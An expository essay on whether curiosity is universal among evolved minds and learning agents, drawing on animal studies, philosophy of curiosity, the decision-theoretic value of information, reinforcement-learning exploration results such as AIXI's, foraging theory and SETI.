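# Curiosity and information-seeking in evolved minds and learning agents

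## What curiosity is and what it would mean for it to be universal

Curiosity is a motive to find things out. Psychologists usually reserve the word for cases where a person or an animal wants information for its own sake, and they have studied it in children, adults and laboratory animals for more than a century. More recently, computer scientists have built learning programs that receive a reward for encountering something new. Many writers predict that any evolved intelligence, on this planet or another, will be curious, and perhaps any capable learning machine as well. Whether they are right depends heavily on how curiosity is defined, because the same behaviour can come from different motives.

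Hannah Griebling and Sarah Benson-Amram, of the University of British Columbia (UBC), gave captive raccoons a clear plastic box with nine entry points, graded from easy to hard and fastened with latches, sliding doors and knobs. Each 20-minute trial began with a single marshmallow inside. According to UBC's *Raccoons solve puzzles for the fun of it, new study finds* (2026), the animals often ate the marshmallow and then went on opening mechanisms they had not yet tried. Experimenters who use such boxes typically lock a solution once the animal has found it, so that it must find another. In their own account for UBC, the researchers say they left every solution unlocked, so the raccoons did not have to try a new one.

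The raccoon may have kept working on the box because it expected more food. Opening things had just produced a marshmallow, and the habit could continue after the food was gone. Or a raccoon may find working an unfamiliar mechanism rewarding in the way that eating is, without thinking about the result. Or it may value knowing how the box works. Griebling and Benson-Amram favour intrinsic motivation over hunger and describe the behaviour as "information foraging". However, the absence of a second marshmallow shows only that food did not reward the extra work, not what the animal expected.

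Varying hunger helps test whether an animal is exploring an object because it mistakes it for food. In *Natural curiosity*, the philosopher Nagel (2023) describes a study in which octopuses explored shellfish by touch more when they were hungry, but handled plastic toys equally often whether hungry or fed. A mistake about what is edible would be hard-pressed to explain that. No comparable test separates a drive to investigate from a value placed on finding out, since both predict the same behavior, such as a raccoon pawing at latches. To separate them, we would need to know what the animal would do with its own motive if it could change it, and we have no way to ask.

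The prediction that curiosity is universal therefore splits into three claims.

- The weak claim: any successful agent that faces uncertainty it can reduce will seek useful information.
- The middle claim: such an agent will do so through a curiosity drive, a built-in motive that makes new information rewarding in itself, apart from its later use.
- The strong claim: such an agent will value finding things out as an end, and would keep that value if it could change it.

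Evidence for the weak claim does not by itself support the others. An agent could work out the value of information (how much better it expects to do by observing something before it chooses) and observe only when it is worthwhile. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who write on the risks of advanced AI, base their doubts about curious machines on this gap between the claims.

### Seeking, exploring and playing

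Information-seeking is acting to observe something that reduces uncertainty, whatever the motive. Kidd and Hayden (2015), in *The psychology and neuroscience of curiosity*, describe someone who pays a small amount to learn how a gamble will turn out before deciding whether to take it. On the usual view, that person is seeking information without being curious, because they are paying to make a more profitable choice.

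Non-instrumental information cannot improve any choice the agent faces in its current situation. Ajuwon, Monteiro and colleagues (2024), in *To know or not to know*, review the standard laboratory version. An animal chooses between two options, each of which may or may not deliver food after a short delay. One option immediately signals whether food is coming, and the other leaves the animal in doubt until the delay ends. The signal doesn't affect whether the food comes, so a preference for it looks like a curiosity drive, although the animal may have come to like a signal it associates with eating. Information that is non-instrumental in one situation can also be useful in another. Ajuwon and colleagues expect that such information often helps much later, by giving the animal a richer picture of the world and making it better at solving problems. A drive to seek it could therefore benefit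 a species even if it doesn't help the animal in the experiment.

Neophilia is approach to new things and neophobia is avoidance of them. One animal can show both, edging towards a strange object and then bolting. Play, to condense the ethologist Gordon Burghardt's criteria, is repeated, voluntary behaviour that lacks its usual function in the setting where it occurs and that an animal does when it isn't severely stressed. An animal may learn a lot from playing, but the definition doesn't require it to be seeking information.

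In the technical sense, exploration is broader than curiosity. Peterson (2021) defines exploitation as choosing the most valuable action and exploration as making any other choice, so even a random slip counts as exploration. The usual example is a row of slot machines whose payouts drift over time. A player who always pulls the lever that has paid best so far (exploitation) never learns that another has overtaken it, so occasionally pulling a different lever (exploration) makes sense even for a player who isn't curious about the machines. People explore more than a good strategy requires, though. In an experiment that Kidd and Hayden describe, players chose among four pictures with different payoffs, some familiar and some new. The players tended to choose the new pictures even though newness had no special meaning in the game.

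### What arouses curiosity

Daniel Berlyne, a leading twentieth-century psychologist of curiosity, held that novelty, surprise, complexity and conflict arouse a drive, and that exploring their source reduces it. He observed in *Curiosity and Exploration* (1966) that the first demonstrations of how common and strong exploratory behaviour is had unsettled the prevailing theories of motivation, which explained behaviour by bodily needs and the avoidance of harm. He distinguished perceptual curiosity, which draws an animal to new stimuli and fades with exposure, from epistemic curiosity, which aims at knowledge and which he thought mainly human. He also distinguished the desire for a particular piece of information from the general desire for stimulation that comes with boredom.

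George Loewenstein's 1994 theory places the source of curiosity within the person, as a feeling of deprivation that arises when someone notices a gap in what they know. On his account, a little information increases curiosity and enough satisfies it, as food does with hunger. Kidd and Hayden cite supporting evidence from Kang and colleagues, who asked people trivia questions. People were least curious when they had no idea of the answer or were nearly certain of it, and most curious when they had some idea but little confidence. Some would pay for an answer they could have had for free after the session.

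Berlyne's theory fits the raccoon easily, since an untried latch is new, but Loewenstein's fits only if a raccoon can notice that it does not know something. *A transdisciplinary view on curiosity beyond linguistic humans* (Forss, Ciria and colleagues, 2024) drops that requirement and defines curiosity broadly as the intrinsically motivated acquisition of novel information, so that one concept can cover animals, infants and artificial systems.

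The word "intrinsically" is hard to apply because, as Kidd and Hayden point out, an observer often cannot tell whether a motive is intrinsic. A monkey that works for a view of its surroundings may expect to see something it can act on. Or natural selection may have given monkeys a general policy of gathering information, in which case it is unclear whether the motive is intrinsic. Kidd and Hayden settle for "a drive state for information" and allow it any mixture of internal and external causes. That definition is sensible for a laboratory, but it makes universality too easy to establish. If wanting information for any reason counts as curiosity, most of the difference between the weak claim and the middle claim disappears by definition.

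### Whether a curious creature must know that it does not know

Philosophers have traditionally analysed curiosity as a desire to know, and Haziza (2022) defends a refined version of that view in *Curious to Know*. The view seems to require a curious creature to have some concept of knowledge, and it is controversial whether even monkeys represent their own mental states. In *The Contents and Causes of Curiosity*, Carruthers (2024) argues that a creature can be curious without any concept of minds, because curiosity is an attitude towards a question. On his account, a lost bee flying in loops has a state with the content *where the hive is*, and that state moves it to search even if the bee doesn't represent itself as ignorant.

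Something must still trigger the attitude, and the obvious candidate is ignorance. *The Motoric Theory of Curiosity*, a manuscript on Carruthers's university page, describes how this could work without self-awareness. For example, a chimpanzee hears the second-ranking male threaten the alpha. One population of her neurons represents a win for the alpha and another a win for his rival. Each suppresses the other, and neither reaches the threshold for a prediction, so she looks up to see who wins. In Carruthers's revised version, a separate population of neurons signals ignorance and races against the others, which would explain why curiosity often starts almost at once instead of waiting for recognition to fail. He calls this "model-free" metacognition, meaning that the animal has a signal about its own knowledge without having a model of a mind.

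The manuscript then removes questions from its account of curiosity. Learning is gradual, as when a rat pup gets to know a maze, whereas a simple question is either answered or not. Concepts such as WHERE and WHEN may also be too demanding for an insect. In the simpler account, a signal of ignorance triggers urges to approach, sniff and look, those actions seem attractive, and learning from them is rewarding.

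Nagel agrees that animals can be curious without reflecting on their minds, but she thinks Carruthers is wrong about what curiosity aims at. If curiosity only has to settle an inner wavering, a false belief would do that as well as knowledge would, which makes it harder to see what curiosity is good for. She also thinks his account makes curiosity too reactive. When experimenters returned rats to cages with fresh bedding after 24 hours without food, the rats explored the bedding before touching food in plain view, and they may have done so without anything unexpected in the bedding to prompt them. Nagel proposes instead that curiosity is an appetite for surprise. Creatures like us learn when events violate our expectations, so an animal that finds surprise rewarding is in effect pursuing knowledge, much as thirst serves the body's fluid balance through a few cells that detect salt concentration.

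Goupil and Proust (2023), in *Curiosity as a metacognitive feeling*, argue that curiosity involves a less demanding form of metacognition, in which an animal or infant monitors its own cognition in practice without concepts of mental states. On their account, curiosity is triggered when the creature evaluates its need for information and predicts how likely it is that exploring nearby will yield a worthwhile amount. The resulting feeling drives the search. The *Motoric Theory* manuscript accepts that the underlying signals exist but doubts that such feelings are as widespread among animals as curiosity is.

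Much of this disagreement is about how to describe a signal that most of the parties accept in some form. None of their accounts requires a curious animal to think "I do not know", so the middle claim does not need self-awareness. The strong claim probably does, because an agent that would keep a value when offered the chance to change it must somehow represent that it has the value.

The roundworm *C. elegans*, which has only 302 neurons, is a useful test case. Kidd and Hayden report that on a new patch it searches locally for about 15 minutes, then abruptly sets off in long, directed movements. This strategy works better in the long run than following the scent of food because it also gathers information about where food is. A network of three neurons could plausibly run it. The worm therefore seeks information, but this behaviour doesn't show a curiosity drive, because the information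 serves the search for food throughout. The worm would need some signal of what it has yet to learn to count as curious on either Carruthers's account or Goupil and Proust's.

### Agents, rewards and kinds of training

In machine learning, an agent is a system that receives observations and produces actions. Its policy is the rule that gives the probability of each available action in each situation. Reward is a number the agent receives as it acts, like points in a game. Reinforcement learning adjusts the policy by trial and error so that actions leading to more reward become more likely. An agent needs some exploration to learn this way, but exploration doesn't require curiosity. In one common method, the agent picks an action at random a small percentage of the time and otherwise takes the action it currently rates highest.

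Nagel's example of an incurious agent is AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself. It received +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss, and nothing for learning, yet it still became superhuman. This is a real but limited counterexample to the middle claim, because the whole board is visible and a game averages 40 moves a side, so informative feedback always comes soon. Nagel expects incurious agents to do badly in the natural world, where much is hidden and rewards are sparse.

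AlphaZero's training was outcome-based, meaning that it rewarded only success at the task. Developers now train language models this way too, for instance by rewarding a correct final answer, but only after pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next piece of text in a fixed collection. During pretraining, the model processes an enormous amount of text but does not choose any of it, so it is not seeking information.

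A designer can also add an intrinsic reward, which is computed from the agent's own experience, such as how surprising an observation was. A program with that reward has a curiosity drive by construction, and on Nagel's account an animal's curiosity is little more than such a drive. It is much harder to say whether the program has anything like the feeling Goupil and Proust describe. An agent without an intrinsic reward might still be curious, because training on success alone could produce a policy that investigates new things whether or not they help. One would have to test the trained agent to find out.

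### Universal over what

"Universal" can refer to several populations, and the prediction changes with each. If it means all life, it includes organisms with no nervous system, for which even information-seeking is hard to establish. If it means all mobile animals, the weak claim looks plausible, given what a worm can do, but the middle claim needs evidence from many branches of the animal kingdom. The *Motoric Theory* manuscript calls bees curious but also states that no data show that the mechanisms in insects resemble those in mammals.

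Writers on alien minds usually have technological species in mind, and we know of only one. Curiosity might be common to all such species because a species without it never develops technology, in which case we could infer little from it about intelligence in general. Learning agents are the widest population, since people can build them to order. AlphaZero learns successfully without a curiosity drive, which refutes the unqualified claim that every successful learner has one. A defender of the middle claim has to name the conditions under which the drive appears, such as hidden information, rare rewards or a long life in a changing world, and those conditions can be tested.

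## When information is worth its cost

Decision theory, the mathematical study of choice under uncertainty, gives some of these conditions an exact form. Take an agent that wants nothing but a good payoff. It can choose now, or it can observe something and then choose. Write $P$ for the agent's probabilities, $U(a,s)$ for the payoff (utility) of act $a$ when the world is in state $s$, and $x$ for the result of the observation. The value of information is then

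$$\sum_x P(x)\,\max_a \sum_s P(s \mid x)\,U(a,s)\;-\;\max_a \sum_s P(s)\,U(a,s)$$

In the first term, the agent sees a result, revises its probabilities by Bayes's rule and takes the act that now looks best. The outer sum averages over the results it might see. In the second term, the agent takes the act that looks best without seeing a result first.

### Good's theorem

The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that free information never has negative value for a Bayesian agent, meaning one that updates its probabilities by Bayes's rule and maximises expected utility. Skyrms, in *The Value of Knowledge*, sets out the proof in a few lines. Bayes's rule lets us write both terms using a single table of numbers, with a row for each possible result and a column for each act:

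$$g(x,a)=\sum_s P(x\mid s)\,P(s)\,U(a,s)$$

The value of an observation can be worked out from a table with a row for each possible result and a column for each act. Each entry is the act's expected payoff given that result, multiplied by the result's probability. An agent that acts without observing must choose one column, and its expected payoff is that column's total. An agent that observes first can choose the largest entry in each row, so its total is at least as large, and it is larger unless one act is best whatever the result. An observation therefore has value only if it might change what the agent does.

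The idea is older than Good's paper. According to Skyrms, Frank Ramsey sketched a version in two unpublished manuscript pages in the 1920s, and L. J. Savage proved a form of it in 1954. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, identifies Hosiasson's work from 1931 as a neglected forerunner.

The proof of Good's theorem needs several assumptions, and Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, calls the conclusion "clearly false" without them. The observation must cost nothing and must not change the situation. Skyrms recalls a film in which Costello has to keep a match dry and checks that it is dry by lighting it, which uses it up. The agent must also be certain that it will update correctly and act on the update, since someone who always picks the worst act after learning the facts would do better not to learn them.

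The proof also relies on Savage's decision theory, which keeps acts separate from the states of the world. It fails in evidential decision theory, which rates an act by how good the news of performing it would be. Skyrms shows this with a variant of Newcomb's problem. A reliable predictor has put a million dollars in an opaque box only if she expects the player to take that box alone and leave a visible thousand dollars. Before he chooses, she offers him a free look inside. A player who follows evidential decision theory expects that after looking he will take both the box and the thousand dollars, whatever he sees. Taking both is evidence that the million isn't there, so he refuses to look. *Can free evidence be bad?* shows that the theorem also does not extend to agents whose probabilities are imprecise, on several plausible theories of how such agents should choose.

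For evolved minds, the most troublesome assumption is probably that no one else reacts. *The value of information in signals and cues* (Lachmann, 2013) describes two females choosing between males of different quality. Once one female can tell the males apart, she won't keep choosing at random, because switching to the better male would raise her fitness from 3 to 5. But at equilibrium, when both females have adjusted to each other, her average fitness is lower than it was without the extra information.

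### A known option and an unknown one

Getting information usually means giving something up, so consider an agent that can learn about an option only by trying it. One option is known to give a reward of 0.5 each time. The other gives either 0.9 every time, with probability 0.4, or 0.1 every time, with probability 0.6, so its expected reward is 0.42. Trying the second option once reveals which reward it gives.

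With one choice left, the agent should take the known option, which pays 0.5, because the unknown one pays only 0.42 on average. With two left, it should try the unknown option first. If that option pays 0.9, the agent chooses it again. Otherwise, it switches to the known option. The second choice then averages 0.66, bringing the expected total to 1.08, compared with 1.00 for taking the known option twice.

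The formula for the value of information gives the expected gain from knowing the unknown option's payoff before a single choice as 0.66 − 0.50 = 0.16. Trying the option to find out lowers the expected payoff of that choice by 0.08. The agent takes this loss once and gains 0.16 on every later choice, so with $n$ choices left, exploring gains $0.16(n-1) - 0.08$, or 1.36 when $n = 10$.

Now suppose that the trial kills the agent with probability $d$ before it collects anything. With ten choices left, an agent that survives the trial expects 6.36 in total, and playing safe gives 5.00. Exploring is better only if $(1-d) \times 6.36$ exceeds 5, so $d$ must be below about 0.21. With two choices left, the limit is only about 0.07. Having more choices left raises the limit, but never above about 0.24, because an agent that dies also loses every future payoff from the option it already knew.

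When observations are noisy, one trial may not settle the matter, so the agent also has to decide when to stop looking. In *How Much Evidence Should One Collect?*, Heesen (2013) analyses a simple version of this problem and finds that it is best to collect only a little evidence, unless the potential loss from a wrong conclusion is very large compared with the cost of collecting it.

### General solutions and cheap substitutes

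In the 1970s the statistician John Gittins found an exact solution for a family of such problems. In these problems, the agent repeatedly picks one of several independent options, the options it leaves alone don't change, and a payoff one step later counts for a fixed fraction $\gamma$ of the same payoff now. Each option has a Gittins index, which depends only on that option. The index is the sure payment per round that would leave the agent indifferent between taking the payment forever and trying the option, with the freedom to switch to the payment later. The best policy is to pick the option with the highest index in every round.

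For the unknown option above, the index is $(0.42 - 0.06\gamma)/(1 - 0.6\gamma)$. If an agent cares only about the present ($\gamma = 0$), the index is 0.42, the option's mean payoff. With $\gamma = 0.9$, which suits an agent that has a one-in-ten chance of dying after each round, the index is 0.80, so the agent should try the unknown option even when the alternative is a sure 0.79. The difference between 0.80 and 0.42 comes entirely from payoffs the agent expects to collect later, although it looks very much like a bonus for uncertainty. It disappears once the agent knows the option's payoff.

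Thompson sampling, which dates from a 1933 paper, is easier to compute and applies more widely. Amin, Gomrokchi and colleagues (2021) describe the general idea in *A Survey of Exploration Methods in Reinforcement Learning*. The agent draws one hypothesis at random, with probability proportional to its belief in that hypothesis, and does what would be best if it were true. In the two-option example, the agent would try the unknown option with probability 0.4 on each choice until it learned the answer, so over ten choices it would almost certainly try it at least once. The method isn't optimal, because the agent would be just as likely to try the option on its last choice, when a sure 0.5 is better than an average of 0.42.

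The Gittins index stops working when actions change the agent's situation as well as its beliefs, as they do for any animal that moves around. The exact approach is then to plan over beliefs. The agent considers every sequence of actions and observations, what it would believe after each one, and what it would do next. With two actions and two possible observations per step, there are over a million such sequences of ten steps and over a trillion of twenty. Shortcuts exist for special cases, but Amin and colleagues describe practical methods based on this ideal as approximations. These include methods that train an agent on many tasks so that it learns how to explore.

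AIXI, which the computer scientist Marcus Hutter defined in 2000, is the extreme version of this ideal. It considers every computable environment, gives simpler ones more probability, and maximises expected reward. *On the Computability of AIXI* (2015) proves that no finite computation can approximate the exact agent, although a version that only has to come within a small margin of optimal is closer to being computable.

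An agent that can't compute the value of information needs a simpler method, and a curiosity drive could be one. If new things have usually been worth investigating in a species' past, an animal that finds them rewarding could get much of the benefit without the calculation. Field and Bonsall (2017), in *Ignorance can be evolutionarily beneficial*, report that biologists mostly doubt that organisms are strictly Bayesian and suspect that organisms follow rules of thumb, either inherited or learned from experience.

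This makes the middle claim plausible but doesn't establish it, because other simple rules, such as Thompson sampling or an occasional random choice, produce exploration without making information rewarding. Amin and colleagues warn that purely random exploration can slow learning and lead an agent to repeat unsafe actions. Natural selection may therefore favour a more directed rule, though not necessarily a drive.

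### What information is worth to an organism

Following earlier work by McNamara and Dall, Field and Bonsall replace utility with reproductive value and show that Good's result still holds, so free information never lowers an organism's expected reproductive value. They then subtract the reproductive value lost to the time and energy spent looking and listening. If an observation can't improve the organism's choice, making it is a net loss, and the organism does better to stay ignorant. They suggest this could help explain why sleeping animals respond less to their surroundings, as well as moving less. Their model shows that such a state could be advantageous, but not that sleep evolved for that reason.

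Biologists have also measured information in bits, by how much a cue reduces uncertainty about the environment. This quantity is called the mutual information between cue and environment. In *The fitness value of information*, Donaldson-Matasci, Bergstrom and Lachmann (2010) connected it to fitness. They define the fitness value of a cue as the average gain in fitness from responding to it optimally, compared with having no cue, and show that in certain cases this gain equals the mutual information.

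A plant with two kinds of seed illustrates the result. One kind survives only wet years and the other only dry years, and wet and dry years are equally common. Without a cue, the lineage does best by making half of each kind and losing half its seeds every year. Making only one kind would wipe it out in the first bad year. The even split halves the lineage's growth each year compared with perfect foresight, a loss of one bit. If a cue predicts the year correctly 90% of the time, the lineage does best by making 90% of its seeds the predicted kind. It then multiplies each year by about 1.44 times as much as it would without the cue. On a base-2 logarithmic scale that gain is 0.53 bits, which is exactly the mutual information between the cue and the type of year. *Internal cues for optimizing reproduction in a varying environment* describes the same relation for seeds that either germinate or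 stay dormant.

In the model of Donaldson-Matasci and colleagues, the uncertainty of the environment limits how much any cue can be worth. Field and Bonsall point out that this link between uncertainty and value holds only when fitness means the long-term growth rate of a lineage, not the reproductive value of an individual. It can also fail when each organism senses its own signal. Kobayashi and Sughiyama found in *Fitness Gain of Individually Sensed Information by Cells* (2019) that such signals are worth more on average than their mutual information, because selection favours the organisms that happened to receive better signals.

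A seed that responds to rain gains from information without seeking it, let alone being curious about it. For an agent that does have to go and look, several circumstances make looking worthless or harmful:

- It has no memory. An agent that forgets its trial of the unknown option gets 0.42 and then 0.5, which is less than it would get by playing safe twice.
- Its life is short. With one choice left, a trial has no later choice to improve.
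- It has no choice to change. Field and Bonsall give the example of an animal facing a predator when only one action leads to survival. An animal may also notice a cue and be unable to respond to it.
- The world is fixed. If an option has been bad for thousands of generations, natural selection can build in an aversion and no individual needs to try it. A world that changes too fast has a similar effect, since yesterday's trial then reveals nothing about today.
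- Trials are lethal. In the example, a risk above 0.24 rules out exploring however long the agent might live.

### Stopping too soon and never stopping

Even where none of these applies, an agent that correctly weighs the value of information may never learn what it needs to know. Good's theorem uses the agent's own probabilities to compare looking with not looking, and those probabilities may be badly wrong.

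Hutter had conjectured that AIXI would eventually learn to do well in any computable environment. *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) defines two precise versions of this goal. An agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every environment of a given class, its expected reward eventually approaches the best it could get from its current position. It is weakly asymptotically optimal if this holds on average over time, so it may keep making mistakes as long as they become rarer. Laurent Orseau had already disproved the conjecture in *Optimality issues of universal greedy agents with static priors* (2010), and he extended the result to any fixed prior, meaning the probabilities an agent starts with. Lattimore and Hutter explain that the key step in his proof was showing that AIXI eventually stops exploring.

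*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) gives a small example of how this happens. A safe lever always gives a reward of 0.5. A second lever gives nothing until some unknown moment and 1 from then on, but the agent thinks there is an even chance that it will always give nothing. With $\gamma = 0.9$, trying the second lever once at the start raises the agent's expected reward per step from 0.5 to 0.5875. Suppose the agent instead tries it at step 100 and gets nothing. The probability that the lever will never give a reward is now 102/103, and another try would give up a tenth of the value of playing safe for at most a 1/103 chance of success. The agent never pulls it again. If the lever starts giving rewards at step 1,000, the agent will keep collecting half of what it could have had, though it has made no error by its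 own standards.

The starting probabilities can also prevent exploration altogether. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) construct a "dogmatic prior", which gives heavy weight to a world that looks normal while the agent follows a certain policy but gives zero reward forever once it deviates. The agent keeps to the policy unless it expects very little reward from doing so, and because it never deviates, it never learns whether deviating is really that bad. Such a prior can be built for almost any policy a computer could carry out. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) concludes more generally that, under any prior that gives every environment some weight, maximising expected reward does not produce enough exploration for asymptotic optimality.

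This is a difficulty for the weak claim, because an agent may pass up useful information that it doesn't expect to be useful. An animal's inherited fears would serve as its prior, and whether they are dogmatic or sensible depends on how dangerous its ancestors' world was.

The usual remedy is to add exploration beyond what expected reward justifies. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019) describes an agent, Inq, that is more inclined to explore the more it expects to learn and is "distracted from reward maximization by its inquisitiveness". This is effectively a curiosity drive, and it earns Inq the strong guarantee, provided the agent isn't too farsighted. Thompson sampling is an alternative to such a drive. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) recommends it for the same purpose, and Cohen and colleagues confirm that it achieves the weak guarantee.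 Much simpler rules don't work in such general environments. For example, an agent that explores at random with steadily falling probability can miss events that it could observe only at ever longer intervals.

Cohen and colleagues then prove that exploring this much is dangerous. They assume that no course of action in the true environment leads to nearly maximal reward forever. If an asymptotically optimal agent stopped trying something, it would be ignoring a possible world, consistent with everything it has seen, in which one more try would bring maximal reward from then on. The guarantee covers that world too, so the agent must keep trying everything forever, including whatever would destroy it. If each such attempt carries even a 1% risk, the chance of surviving a thousand of them is about 0.004%. With probability 1, therefore, the agent either destroys itself or becomes incapacitated,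 meaning that it permanently loses the ability to bring about its own destruction (for the weak version of the guarantee, it loses regular opportunities to do so).

Most work on reinforcement learning avoids the problem by assuming that an agent can recover from every mistake. Lattimore and Hutter note that without this assumption, an agent stuck in an inescapable trap still counts as optimal, because it can do nothing better from there. They also prove that no deterministic computable agent is even weakly asymptotically optimal. So the theorem about destruction describes an ideal that no animal comes near, and it doesn't imply that curious animals will die out. It does show that an agent in a dangerous world can't be sure of both learning everything useful and staying safe. Cohen and colleagues therefore see AIXI's decision to stop exploring as reasonable. They propose an agent that leaves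 exploration to a mentor, defers to the mentor more often when it expects to learn more, and in the long run does at least as well as the mentor.

The theory therefore supports the weak claim, that a successful agent will seek information, only if the agent can remember the result, has later choices that the result might change, lives in a world that is uncertain but stable enough to learn about, can try an option without losing too much, and doesn't start out convinced that looking is pointless or fatal. None of these conditions concerns the agent's motive for looking. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) contrasts AIXI, which explores only when it expects exploring to be useful and stops once it is certain enough, with agents that receive a bonus for novelty. Both kinds of agent could make the same first trial of an unknown option, so we can't tell from the trial's usefulness which kind evolution or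 training will produce.

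## Arguments for and against curiosity in any intelligent mind

Evolution might produce minds that investigate only when they expect a benefit, or minds that like investigating. The difference is especially important to writers on extraterrestrial life. Gilster and Cooper (2020), in *SETI and Altruism*, discuss why aliens might broadcast their existence, and Gilster wonders in passing whether curiosity is a universal trait of intelligence. Because we have no aliens to study, an argument that curiosity is universal has to start from problems that living things would face anywhere.

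### From food to ideas

Todd and Miller (2017), in *The Evolutionary Psychology of Extraterrestrial Intelligence*, start with the search for food. Water and minerals collect in certain places, and plants and animals tend to reproduce close to where they live, so resources come in patches. Todd and Miller expect this wherever life evolves, whether on a rocky planet, under the ice of a moon or in the turbulence of a gas giant. An animal moving through such a world must keep choosing between feeding where it is (exploiting) and leaving to look for another patch (exploring).

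The marginal value theorem, which the ecologist Eric Charnov published in 1976, gives the best moment to leave. A forager should go when its current rate of finding food drops below the average rate it could get across the whole environment, counting the time it spends travelling. Suppose that all patches are alike. Let $g(t)$ be the food an animal has found after $t$ minutes in a patch, and let $\tau$ be the travel time to the next one. The best leaving time $t^*$ then satisfies

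$$g'(t^*)=\frac{g(t^*)}{t^*+\tau}$$

The left side is the current rate, and the right side is the average over a full cycle of travelling and feeding. For example, a bush might yield 10 berries in the first minute, then 8, 6, 4 and 2. If the next bush is four minutes away, the animal should stay for four minutes, which brings in 28 berries every eight minutes, or 3.5 a minute. A fifth minute would add only 2 berries. If the next bush is half a minute away, the animal should leave after two minutes, for an average of 7.2 berries a minute.

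Few animals could work this out, and Todd and Miller don't expect them to. An organism only has to do better than its rivals, so evolution tends to produce quick rules that work well enough. One rule is to leave after a set time without a find, called a giving-up time. Another is area-restricted search, in which each find makes the animal take shorter steps or turn more sharply, which keeps it nearby. After a long gap without a find, it gradually straightens its path and ranges further. People use similar rules. In a computer game about fishing a series of ponds, players came close to the best possible catch by using a giving-up time to decide when to move on.

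Exploring, in this sense, means looking for food, which need not involve learning. The forager in Charnov's theorem already knows how rich the average patch is. Real animals have a reason to sample patches because they don't know this, but they can follow a rule for when to leave a patch without finding information rewarding.

Todd and Miller argue that evolution copied and modified the mechanisms that guided the search for food until they also guided the search for mates, and later for ideas. For example, a female sage grouse has to decide how long to inspect one male before moving on to the next. A person with three minutes to name as many animals as possible lists lions, tigers and pumas, then switches to pets or farm animals. Todd and Miller include intellectual curiosity among the abilities that may have arisen this way and may still show traces of their origin.

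Some evidence suggests that foraging and mental search share mechanisms. Todd and Miller cite Thomas Hills's argument that dopamine systems for finding food became the basis for directing attention and for planning. They also cite an experiment in which people who stayed longer in each patch of a spatial foraging task later stayed longer with each patch of memory in an anagram puzzle.

Todd and Miller see another possible trace of foraging in the way people search memory. Walking to a distant patch takes energy, but switching from big cats to farm animals may take almost no mental effort, and useful memories may not lie near one another. If people still search memory patch by patch, they may have inherited the habit from foragers. Todd and Miller's own example weakens this argument. People who list animals switch categories when doing so lets them name the most animals, as the marginal value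 theorem predicts. A method that works so well in memory could have evolved there separately. That would still support the prediction that aliens search efficiently for ideas, but not that they do so with mechanisms inherited from foraging.

Todd and Miller predict that some evolutionary leftovers would get in the way of learning. A species that thinks about ideas with mental tools that evolved for food may hoard ideas too, even though sharing an idea usually doesn't reduce its value to the owner. They also propose that an intelligent alien species may evolve "intellectual disgust", an aversion to bad ideas that grew out of the aversion to rotten meat, and so would avoid some information as well as seek it.

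They limit the argument to minds that evolved naturally and haven't yet re-engineered themselves. They think engineered minds may not be bound to these pathways and may find better methods.

### Whether evolution would make information rewarding

This is a good argument for the weak claim among evolved minds. The middle claim needs a reason why selection would make information itself rewarding. *Consciousness* (2025) offers one, building on the neuroscientist Jaak Panksepp's proposal that animals have an emotion, which he called SEEKING, that makes spontaneous exploration pleasant. Animals capable of open-ended learning gain knowledge by looking and moving around, and knowledge is adaptive, so selection should favour animals that enjoy exploring. *Using the VIA Classification to Advance a Psychological Science of Virtue* makes a similar case for mammals and other large-brained animals, whose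 undirected exploration may prove useful later.

Both accounts explain why a drive would be worth having, but not why every intelligent lineage would evolve one instead of some other rule.

In *Logic, passion and the problem of convergence*, McShea (2017) draws on Hume to separate the capacity for wanting and feeling from the capacity for reasoning. Given certain assumptions, he expects thinking species on other worlds to reason in similar ways, but he thinks they are much less likely to share our wants and emotions. A curiosity drive is a kind of want, so aliens might weigh evidence much as we do but have no desire to seek it. *Life, its origin, and its distribution* (2025) proposes, on different grounds, that minds elsewhere are far more diverse than people who search for alien technology suppose.

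Todd and Miller expect disgust in any intelligent species because parasites evolve wherever life does. A similar argument for curiosity would require a universal problem that only a drive could solve. Efficient search doesn't meet that requirement, since simple rules handle it well.

### The species we could hear from

We could test these arguments only on species we detect, and those would be a biased sample. The search for extraterrestrial intelligence looks for signs of technology visible from light years away. Döbler and Carbon (2024), in *Inferring their minds and analysing our beliefs*, point out that this method limits which species we can contact. A species that builds a transmitter must know some physics, so any species we hear from must have investigated its world, however rare such investigation is among intelligent species.

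If one intelligent species in a hundred had a curiosity drive, and the drive made a species a hundred times more likely to build a transmitter, about half of the species we heard from would have it. The same selection bias applies to us, because only a species that investigates its world would ask whether others do. Our own curiosity is therefore weak evidence that curiosity is common.

Döbler and Carbon work on "exopsychology", which includes the study of what alien minds might be like, and are wary of generalising from human curiosity. They question whether the human desire to explore, to which other writers have traced space exploration, is enough to predict interstellar exploration even by humans. People differ in how strongly they have the relevant motives. Döbler and Carbon prefer to ask what a species needs to produce detectable technology. Their answer includes a body that can manipulate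 its surroundings and, probably, enough social coordination to pass skills on. A species could meet those requirements with or without a curiosity drive.

According to *The Ones Who Look Outward* (Brownlie, 2026), Chinese imperial astronomers continuously recorded comets and novae for centuries, largely to serve the calendar and the court. Brownlie, an electrical engineer, considers curiosity about remote things an unreliable by-product of abilities that evolved for other purposes. He thinks the rarest step may be sustaining inquiry across generations, which takes teaching, instruments and patronage. He acknowledges that he has only one planet's history to go on. If he is right, a signal from another species would be evidence about its institutions as much as about its members' curiosity.

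A signal from an alien species would be evidence that the species wanted contact, or at least didn't avoid it. Leonard David, a columnist for Space.com, reports that a researcher named Geslin has added a "contact-willingness factor" to the Drake equation, which estimates how many civilisations we could detect. Todd and Miller expect prudent aliens to reveal very little about themselves, so a curious species might listen without ever transmitting.

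### Investigating without a drive

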